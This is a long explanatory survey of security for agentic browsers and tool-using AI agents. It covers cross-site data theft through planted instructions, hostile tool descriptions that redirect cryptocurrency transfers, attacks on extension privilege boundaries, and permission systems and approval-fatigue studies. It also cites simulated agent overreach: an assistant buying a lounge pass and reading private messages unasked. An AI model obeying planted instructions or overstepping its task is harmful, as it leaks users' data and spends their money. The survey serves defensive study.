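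The lists do not stop every planted instruction. A review could contain an instruction to copy a private letter into the "special requests" box of the booking form. The lists would permit this because they allow the assistant to read the mailbox and type on the travel site. They would also permit it to cancel the user's other trips, since that happens on the travel site too.

Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable sites. Without a read-only list, the webmail would presumably have to be a site where the assistant can click, and only Chrome's other checks, such as asking the user before sending a message, would prevent it from forwarding mail. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the limit to relevant origins but did not mention a separate read-only list.

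Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Keeping page content away from the gating function addresses part of this objection. It doesn't help when a hostile page gets the planning model to propose a relevant-sounding site, such as a second travel agency that the attacker controls.

### Tests of agentic browsers

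Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested their seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes, put some of the pages in embedded frames or separate tabs, and asked each agent what it could see and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its agent mode:

| Browser agent | Reads embedded frames from other origins | Reads other tabs from other origins | Types into a page at the user's request |
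|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After switching to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

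The agents that could act on pages were also the ones that read frames from other sites. An attacker can combine these abilities to take data from one site and enter it in another. Firefox had the least risky design, though its agent could not carry out tasks such as booking a flight. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, Firefox sent the model only the text of the main page, without the embedded frames.

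The researchers succeeded in stealing data only on Atlas in agent mode. They took data from an embedded page and, in another test, from the page around it. The instruction on the page was obvious, and the user asked the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined the report because the report did not include a complete prompt injection. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for the attack but refused the instruction. The study does not show how often an attacker could overcome that refusal.

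In the design that Parker describes, Chrome's origin lists keep the model from seeing frames from unrelated sites, yet Chrome's agent read such frames in the test. The simpler first version of the design may explain this, though the test could not identify the cause.

Some information crossed between sites without any attack. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed animals from several of Alice's pages because it had kept them in its chat history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that an agent could store a false phone number from a fake bank page in the same way and give it to the user weeks later, when the number might no longer be associated with the site it came from. The researchers advise people to avoid these browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner says in the University of Washington's account of the study that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

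*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often such attacks succeed. In its tests, agents handled private information on one page, such as a bank account or an email, and then visited a second page containing a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information on the second page. Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs. With the open-source browser BrowserOS and the model GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the pair of sites. Most of the pages were imitations, and newer models may resist better, but these were complete attacks, which the earlier study lacked.

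Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. When one page contained another in a frame and the user asked for a summary of everything to be posted, BrowserOS copied the private data every time. It did not copy the data when the two pages were separate and neither contained a planted instruction.

Agents also have internal boundaries that can fail. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven agent extensions. Much like Chrome extensions, all nine had a privileged part that handled the user's instructions and a less privileged part that handled web pages. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the less privileged part through a memory error, and they reproduced such a takeover on an older version of Chromium with known flaws. From there, they could read stored data such as chat histories or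 account keys in all nine. In eight, they could also send the agent instructions as if they were the user.

In an ordinary browser, the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach other websites, but here the agent could reach them on the attacker's behalf. The privileged part did not check whether an instruction came from the panel where the user types. Chrome supplies the sender's origin with each message, so developers could have added the check in a few lines of code. AdBlock had a similar weakness in 2011, when its core trusted messages from its content script.

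### Agents that have to carry data between sites

The main objection to applying browser boundaries to agents is that many tasks, like the Lisbon booking, require an agent to carry data between sites. Most websites work without reading each other's pages, but the flight assistant couldn't book the right flight if a rule kept the conference dates out of the travel site.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks that could make several agents repeat false information, log the user into an attacker's account or leak data from sites where the user was logged in. The company did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. The paper also shows how much a strict boundary would limit what agents can do.

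One remedy Trail of Bits proposes is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's logins. This would protect the accounts, but the flight assistant could not search the mailbox unless the user logged in again there. Trail of Bits also proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. An agent that had read nothing could send requests to any site. After reading one site, it could send requests only to that site, and after reading two it could send none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced it. The flight assistant could therefore send no more requests once it had read both the mailbox and the travel site.

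Listing the allowed sites for each task is a compromise. It lets the assistant move data between the two sites it needs and keeps the assistant away from the user's bank, insurer and employer. The assistant gets much less access than if it could reach every account. This works well when the user can name the sites in advance, but it is less useful for open-ended research, where the assistant finds sites along the way.

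Lists of allowed sites are also based on the assumption that each website is a single party, which is not true of mail or social media. Anyone can send the user an email, and it will have the same origin as the user's private mail. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a hostile direct message on Instagram, which led an agent to leak contact names or parts of other messages. A list that included Instagram would have let the agent read both the attacker's message and the private ones.

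*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes tighter limits within each site. Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click at a given point on the screen could open an email or delete it. The system instead checks the requests that clicks eventually cause the browser to send to the website, because these have a stable meaning. Website owners publish a list, called an agent sitemap, that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". They or another trusted party also write policies, such as one that allows an order up to a certain price.

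At the start of a task, before seeing any web pages, a model reads the user's request and chooses the smallest set of policies that covers it. The user confirms the choice, and the permissions then stay fixed. The system can also count requests, because an agent with a 50-dollar limit might otherwise place two orders of 49 dollars each. For the Lisbon trip, it could allow one booking for up to 300 euros and no cancellations. If a review contained an instruction to cancel the user's other trips, it would then have no effect.

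Meng and colleagues tested how well three leading models chose policies on shopping, travel and programming sites. The models chose exactly the right set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. For shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. To test enforcement, the researchers simulated an agent completely under an attacker's control by replacing it with scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code. The system blocked all 12. It slowed page loading by 7% to 15%.

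All 12 attacks required an action that the policies did not allow. ceLLMate "cannot prevent misuse of actions that are intentionally permitted by policy", and it does not track where data came from, so the private letter in the "special requests" box could still get through as part of a permitted booking. It also relies on the user to name the websites. If the user only asked to book a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros, ceLLMate would grant no access until the user named the travel site and the mail service.

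It also depends on website owners to write accurate sitemaps and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues argue that owners have good reason to protect their users and already maintain similar files. But the extension developers in the 2012 study also had reasons to protect their users, and many neglected simpler precautions. When a sitemap is incomplete, users have only the protection that the browser and the model already provide.

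The private letter is a problem of data flow. Wang and colleagues address it with a system called SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier items it used and copies their labels to the new text. Before the agent types that text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops and prompts the user.

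In the researchers' main tests, SOPGuard reduced leaks in BrowserOS to zero. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. One weakness is that the model assigns some of the labels itself, possibly after reading hostile text. Instructions designed to confuse the labeling increased leaks only slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. Smaller models made more labeling mistakes.

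When SOPGuard detects an agent carrying data between sites, it asks the user to approve the transfer. On the Lisbon trip, it would ask when the assistant typed the conference dates from the mailbox into the travel site's search form. If a hostile review later caused the assistant to copy a private letter into the booking form, SOPGuard would ask again. Both warnings would name the same two sites.

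## Permissions declared in a manifest

Chrome asks the user to accept an extension's manifest before the extension first runs, whereas SOPGuard asks for approval while the agent is working. Asking beforehand only works if somebody can predict what a program will need. That is a reasonable expectation for an ad blocker, but much less so for an assistant that has to look up a conference's dates before it can book a flight.

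### A small manifest, line by line

Google Mail Checker, an extension that shows the number of unread messages, was among the most popular in Chrome's gallery in May 2011. A simplified manifest with the permissions it requested looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "Google Mail Checker",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": [
    "tabs",
    "http://*.google.com/",
    "https://*.google.com/"
  ]
}
```

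The name and version give the extension no access. The "tabs" line lets it see the addresses of the pages the user opens. The last two lines grant access to sites. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Chrome Extensions* that such a line lets an extension insert content scripts into the site's pages and lets its core fetch data from the site with the user's cookies. The star matches any Google address of that form, including calendars and documents, although the extension only counted mail.

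Chrome would block this extension from reading bookmarks or fetching a page from the user's bank, because neither is on the list. If an update adds permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user approves them. Manifest V3, the current format, lists sites separately from other permissions.

Some permissions allow more than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested a webmail system that put the user's session number in the page address. An extension with the "tabs" permission could read that number and, if it also had access to the mail server, send mail as the user. The researchers also showed that an extension with access only to Yahoo could make the browser contact Google by changing the source address of an element in a Yahoo page. They used this method to flood a server with requests, but it could also send data out of a page. Limiting an extension's site access therefore does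 more to restrict which sites it can read than where it can send that data.

### Honest developers with buggy code

Most of the 25 Firefox extensions that Barth and colleagues examined in 2010 did not need their full access. Reducing it would have been difficult, because 19 of them used more powerful interfaces than their work required. An extension that only had to save a setting might do it through an interface that could write any file. Chrome, as a new browser, could offer narrower interfaces from the start.

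Chrome's designers assumed that extension developers were honest but made mistakes, and that the attacker was a website exploiting those mistakes. A manifest then helps even if the user never reads it, because an attacker who takes over the mail counter can reach the user's Google pages but not their bank account. Carlini and colleagues later found that permissions made many real flaws less severe.

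The manifest protects users much less when the developer is the attacker, because the developer can request whatever permissions the attack needs. Liu and colleagues built an extension called Bang! to show this. It requested "tabs" and access to every site, received commands through Chrome's automatic updates, and sent spam from the user's own webmail account. The request would not have looked suspicious, since 19 of the 30 most popular extensions also had access to every site. An extension that steals passwords can request the same access that an ad blocker needs to work.

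Malicious extensions were common by the mid-2010s. *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* (Heule, Rifkin and colleagues) cites research that found 140 of them in the Chrome Web Store, and an estimate that about 5% of people visiting Google had at least one installed.

### Requests for every site

In April 2015 Heule and colleagues read the manifests of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions. More than 71% of the extensions, and 88% of the top 50, triggered the warning that the extension could read and change all the user's data on the websites they visit. The researchers did not check how many of these extensions needed that access.

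Developers had reasons to request more access than they needed. The available permissions were coarse, so even a careful developer often could not request less. The rule about updates also made it safer to request everything at the start. If a new feature needed another permission, the extension would be disabled on each user's machine until that user agreed, and some users would remove it instead. An extension kept the access it had been granted for as long as it was installed, which made popular extensions attractive to attackers.

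Chrome later added optional permissions, which an extension requests when it is about to use them. Heule and colleagues objected that these were just as coarse and often covered far more than the feature needed. Permissions tied to a click, such as activeTab, are narrower. From version 70, released in October 2018, Chrome also let users restrict any extension to chosen sites or require a click before it could read a page. A click is good evidence that the user wants this extension on this page now, which a manifest can't provide. Requiring a click suits a dictionary or a screenshot tool, but not an ad blocker, which has to act before the user sees the page.

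Heule and colleagues proposed controlling what an extension does with data after reading it. A mail counter, for example, could read Gmail without any permission, but could then contact only Gmail. To have a dictionary extension look up a word on its own server, the user would pass it the word through the browser's "Share with" menu. SOPGuard uses labels to apply much the same idea to agents.

### What agent permissions can express

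People who set up agents also tend to grant too much. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. Agents add to the problem by choosing unnecessarily powerful tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time.

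Agents get much of their access to online accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in a user's account without knowing the password. The user approves one or more scopes, each covering a kind of action, such as reading mail or making transfers. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object that a scope does not specify the amount or the recipient, so someone who wants an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob has to let it make transfers in general. They argue that finer scopes would not solve this, because a bank can't list every combination of amount and recipient, and some amounts have to be calculated during the task, such as a quarter of the balance in another account.

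*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes and looks for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. The system treats a scope that allows more tools as more sensitive, and calculates which set has the lowest total sensitivity. It asks the user to grant any missing scopes and blocks calls outside the set. The paper also applies this calculation to existing connectors between assistants and online services, and finds six with more access than necessary.

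But a task does not always have one smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. To read the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's database service, an agent could use a scope that covers 286 operations, including changes to data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 operations across many more services. Neither scope contains the other, and which is safer depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks. Xu found such ties in about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's tables and 3.2% of those generated from Google's, though real tasks may differ. When a system returns only one of the tied options, it makes a choice about risk that the user never sees, so Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

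*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Chrome's manifest. It is designed for MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. Many of these run directly on the user's computer with the user's full access, as plugins did. An AgentBound manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, taken largely from Android's permissions. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders or web addresses, and a sandboxed container blocks everything else. This second step improves on the extension manifest because a server whose manifest lists network access can still reach only the addresses the user has approved.

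The researchers had a model write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code and sent 96 of them to the developers. They report that 80.9% were correct, but that figure comes from 17 acceptances and four rejections, and 74% of the developers never replied. A comparison with handwritten manifests is more informative. The model's manifests were identical to these for 28 of 48 servers, and most of the differences were capabilities the model had left out. Such omissions would stop a server from working properly but would not expose the user.

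In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped a maps tool from contacting an attacker's address. It could not stop an attack by a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the agent made the transfers through a different server that had permission to make them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments, the details that the model fills in when it makes a call. A rule can allow an agent to send Slack messages only to Alice, or to read only the 20 most recent emails. Ordinary software compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows, so a planted instruction can't override the check.

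*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) applies limits of this kind to the approvals users give while an agent works. Many agent programs offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool, so a user who always allows file searches in a project folder also allows them in every other folder. The paper's system, ConLeash, describes each tool call by its action, the data's source and destination, and whether the data is sensitive. A user can approve searches in one folder and be prompted again only when a later call goes beyond that approval. Users can also set absolute rules in plain language, such as never sending other people files from outside a given folder.

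Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary tool-level prompts in a study of 16 people. Participants chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The higher rate is good if the limits are sensible, because each lasting approval covered less. But the sample was small, and 13 participants had said beforehand that they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, so they may have been more careful in the study than at home. ConLeash also turned 45 of the participants' 48 plain-language rules into working ones, failing only on vague requests such as "don't touch my photos".

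The researchers report an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but that covers only the rule check. A model first has to classify the call, which takes 4.69 seconds, or about 47 seconds over ten calls, unless the system can reuse earlier classifications. If the model classifies a call wrongly, the rule check will apply the wrong limit.

On the Lisbon trip, the five approaches would give the assistant different amounts of room:

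| Approach | What a permission can specify | Example for the Lisbon trip | Misuse it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | A kind of action in an account | Read mail and make bookings | Booking any flight at any price |
| MiniScope | The smallest set of scopes found for a plan | The same scopes, without permission to send mail | The same misuse of bookings |
| AgentBound | Files, network addresses and devices | The booking tool can contact only the travel site | Any action on the travel site |
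| Progent | Tools and the values given to them | Book a flight to Lisbon for up to 300 euros | Booking a poor flight within the limit |
| ConLeash | Sources, destinations, sensitivity and effects the user has already approved | Email the itinerary to one colleague without asking again | Calls that the model has classified wrongly |

Agent developers have been slow to adopt the finer controls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent could see, but by default did not check whether each call was authorized.

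### A manifest for the flight assistant

A careful developer could combine these ideas in a manifest for the Lisbon booking. The format here is invented, and the software around the model would enforce it:

```
{
  "name": "Flight assistant",
  "sites": ["mail.example", "travel.example"],
  "tools": {
    "search_mail":    { "from": "organizer@conference.example" },
    "search_flights": { "to": "Lisbon" },
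    "book_flight":    { "to": "Lisbon",
                        "max_price_eur": 300,
                        "max_bookings": 1 }
  }
}
```

This is close to least privilege. The assistant can read only the organizer's messages and can't send mail or cancel a trip.

Suppose the assistant then opens the organizer's message and finds no dates, only a link to the program on the conference website. That site is not on the list, so the assistant has to stop. The developer could not have known to list it, because the need for it became clear only when the assistant read the message. Adding the site would solve the problem for this trip, but the next organizer will have a different website, and an airline may send its confirmation code from an address the developer has never heard of.

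A developer who wants the assistant to work for everyone will end up allowing every site, as most popular extensions did. The assistant could then follow the organizer's link, but also a link to an attacker's page. The list of tools would grow in the same way. If the user might someday want to cancel a hotel, the manifest has to include cancellations, and the assistant will be able to make them even while it reads reviews for the Lisbon trip. Shi and colleagues, using flights, email and budgets as examples, argue that rules written for one task are too narrow for the others, and that rules broad enough for every task don't block attacks.

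Lists of forbidden actions can also go wrong. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested fixed rules for agents that run commands on a computer, and the rules gave the intended result in 13 of 14 cases. In the other case, a rule against deleting the whole disk also blocked the deletion of a temporary folder, because the folder's path began with the same slash.

When an extension is installed, its developer can know which permissions it will need, even if the user can't. The same is true of most MCP servers, which is why a model could write fairly good manifests for them by reading their source code. Nobody can know in advance which permissions an agent will need if its next task is unknown, so manifests suit the tools an agent uses better than the agent itself. For example, a booking tool never needs the user's private files, whatever the trip.

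### Permissions derived for each task

If no list fits every task, the system can write a new one for each. Progent has a model draft the rules from the user's request before the agent has read anything else. For the Lisbon trip, these might resemble the manifest above. As the agent works, the model can propose changes, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new rules with the old. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. The MCP specification similarly advises starting with few scopes and requesting more when needed.

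Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions:

| Setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Rules drafted from the request and never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

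Most of the benefit came from the first draft of the rules, which the model wrote before it could see any hostile text. Updating the rules helped even when nobody reviewed the updates that loosened them, probably because many updates tightened them. For example, once the agent had looked up the user's Slack name, it could send messages only to that name. Only 6% of updates loosened the rules, so a reviewer would have had few to check. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a standard set of attacks. Progent also doesn't prevent attacks that stay within the task, such as a review that persuades the assistant to choose one airline over another.

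Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system in which websites work out the permissions themselves. Each website receives the user's request and uses a language model to derive the exact call it should expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account and Citi reports a balance of 400 dollars, Chase will accept only a 100-dollar payment to Citi without asking the user. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. In the researchers' tests, PAuth allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

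Those results depend on demanding assumptions. Every website has to run a language model that translates the request correctly, and the user has to review each task carefully and state it without ambiguity. "Book a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros" is ambiguous because it leaves out the dates, the departure airport and whether the price includes a suitcase. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent could repeat its understanding of the task for the user to confirm. That would help, but it gives the user another question to answer.

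Models also make mistakes when they decide which permissions a task needs. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose OAuth scopes directly, proprietary models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which leading models left out permissions the task required and granted sensitive ones it did not use. Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore not be enough, since it might drop more of the permissions it needs and still keep some it does not. MiniScope avoids this by calculating the scopes from the agent's plan, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it still needed the user's confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

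*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should count such interruptions, along with delays and wrongly blocked actions, when they evaluate these systems. A system that blocks every attack can still fail if people switch it off.

Even a well-written list sometimes has to grow, often because of text the agent has just read. The organizer's message gives the assistant a reason to open the conference website. A message forged in the organizer's name could give it an equally good reason to open an attacker's site. Progent's solver can detect that both requests would expand the rules, but it can't determine which one the user would want.

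## User consent and approval fatigue

When software can't determine whether the user would want an agent to do something, it usually prompts them for permission. The software treats a click on "Allow" as consent, but the user may not have read the prompt or understood what would follow. Informed consent requires the user to notice the request, understand what it allows and what could go wrong, and have a real chance to refuse.

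Approval fatigue, also called consent fatigue, is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. It is only one reason people approve things they would not want. Someone who can't tell what a command does may approve it at the first prompt, and showing that person fewer prompts won't help.

### Install-time permissions on Android

In 2011, each Android app came with a list of permissions, much like a Chrome extension's manifest. Users saw the list just before installing the app and could accept all of it or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether the list informed users in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed 25 others, who each installed a coupon app on their own phone while the researchers watched. The interviewers did not reveal that they were security researchers until the end.

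In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of the ten who knew about it but did not look said they had stopped reading it.

Few people understood the permission list. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Interviewers asked 25 participants whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge, and nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Many people relied on the large category headings, so several thought a permission listed under "Phone calls" let the app listen to their calls.

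People could also refuse an app without understanding its permissions. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe such a case in detail, but two of the five did very badly when asked to explain what permissions meant.

About a fifth of the 25 interviewees knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the interviewees read before installing an app. Reviews could work for an app that thousands of people install in the same form, but they would not work for most agent prompts, because each prompt concerns one user's task at one moment and nobody else has seen it.

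### Browser warnings that people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people do not ignore every security message. The study measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The browsers recorded these responses during ordinary use, so they were real decisions about pages people wanted to visit.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
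|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always right, but connection warnings often resulted from a badly configured website. Chrome repeated them on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the risk. Chrome users clicked through the most common connection error faster and more often than the others (82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate). Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue. Requiring extra clicks did little to deter people, and hardly anyone opened the links that explained the problem.

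Google then redesigned Chrome's connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how the new version replaced technical terms with plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and reduced the risky one to a gray link. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and millions more people a month made the safe choice. But in short surveys testing the new text, most people still misunderstood the threat, so many who made the safe choice did not know why it was safe.

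That is a good result for a browser warning, because Chrome shows one only when it has a specific reason for suspicion, and the user seldom loses much by leaving the page. An agent's approval prompt usually appears because an action belongs to a broad type, such as running a command. Most such actions are harmless, so a bright blue "Deny" button would mostly stop the agent from doing its job.

### Four ways to grant a permission

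Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, argue that users' attention is limited and that designers should ask for it only when the consequences are severe. Their slides for the paper cite an experiment in which 95% of participants consented to fake Windows security prompts. They propose that designers work through a few questions in order to decide how each permission should be granted.

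If the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would only be annoying, the system should grant the permission automatically and show which program used it. If the user starts the action or can change it, the system should use a trusted control, such as a photo picker, which the platform draws on the screen and the program can't operate. The user has to choose a photo anyway, and choosing one also gives the program permission to have it. Chrome's activeTab permission works similarly, as did browsers that made plugins wait for a click before running.

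A prompt is the third choice, for actions that can't be allowed automatically or through trusted controls but can wait for an answer. Warnings at installation are for the remaining actions, such as a security app erasing a stolen phone when its owner can't respond. When Felt and colleagues sorted 83 smartphone permissions this way, they could grant 55% automatically and 23% through trusted controls. Only 16% needed a prompt and 6% a warning at installation. Across 20 popular iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of one prompt for every four apps.

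The same questions could sort the flight assistant's actions:

| Action on the Lisbon trip | Way to grant it | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | Automatic | An entry in a log |
| Hold a seat free of charge for 24 hours | Automatic | A notice with a button to release the seat |
| Read messages about the conference | Trusted control | A picker for choosing the sender or the messages |
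| Buy the ticket | Trusted control | A screen with the dates, fare and baggage, which the user can change before paying |
| Send text from a private letter to the travel site | Prompt | The source of the text and who would receive it |
| Rebook overnight if the airline cancels | Permission in advance | A price limit and an end date |

It is harder to tell who started an action with an agent than with a phone app. The user started the booking, but the assistant chose the steps, so the original request is weak evidence that the user wants it to open a particular message. The controls for mail and payment avoid this problem because the user sees the actual messages or fare. The agent must also be unable to operate these controls, or it could press "Pay" itself.

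### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms that programmers can compare with what they wanted, whereas a prompt may show only a line of code. Some people probably reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the 39% figure is better evidence that users read plans than that they catch dangerous ones.

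The rules users write are clearer evidence that they want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

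*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives two reasons for this behavior, based on 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent had automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so studying the prompt doesn't help the user decide whether to approve it.

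### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

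The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

In 800 cases the automated reviewer blocked a command that the human tester approved, and in six cases the tester refused one that the reviewer allowed. Adding the tester's check would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and both missed the remaining 110.

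Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers guarding their own files might well catch more than 13.6%. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because all the testers worked in it. But people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of the fall.

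The experiment also measured only how often each side missed dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The published results don't include how many safe commands either side would have stopped. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the announcement in August 2026, agreed that constant approvals don't lead to safe behavior, but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

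### Rules that people wrote themselves

If people tire of prompts, they could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read private messages, with no attacker involved.

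One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | User approves each action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
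|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the participants who were originally randomized. The difference between the rules group and the group with the model was less certain.

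The rules were weak because participants avoided committing themselves, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, 199 of that group's 245 cases of overreach still produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let through only 15 cases. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since none of the day's tasks needed it, but participants had to set the rule before they knew what the assistant would try, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

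It is less clear why this group approved more of the prompts it saw. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so removed themselves from the count. That can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the study was not designed to test this. All three groups felt similarly in control.

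Approving overreach can be reasonable. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. Yan counted the call as overreach because it went beyond the assigned task, but a real user might welcome it.

### Why people did better in one study than the other

People asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the unwanted ones in Yan's study and about 14% in Anthropic's. Fatigue can explain only part of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught 17% even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts.

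The two groups also had different jobs. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, so they had reason to stay alert. The testers were busy with coding work and saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, and most people already have a view on whether strangers should read their messages. Judging a shell command takes more knowledge, and the one in the experiment didn't threaten anything that belonged to the tester.

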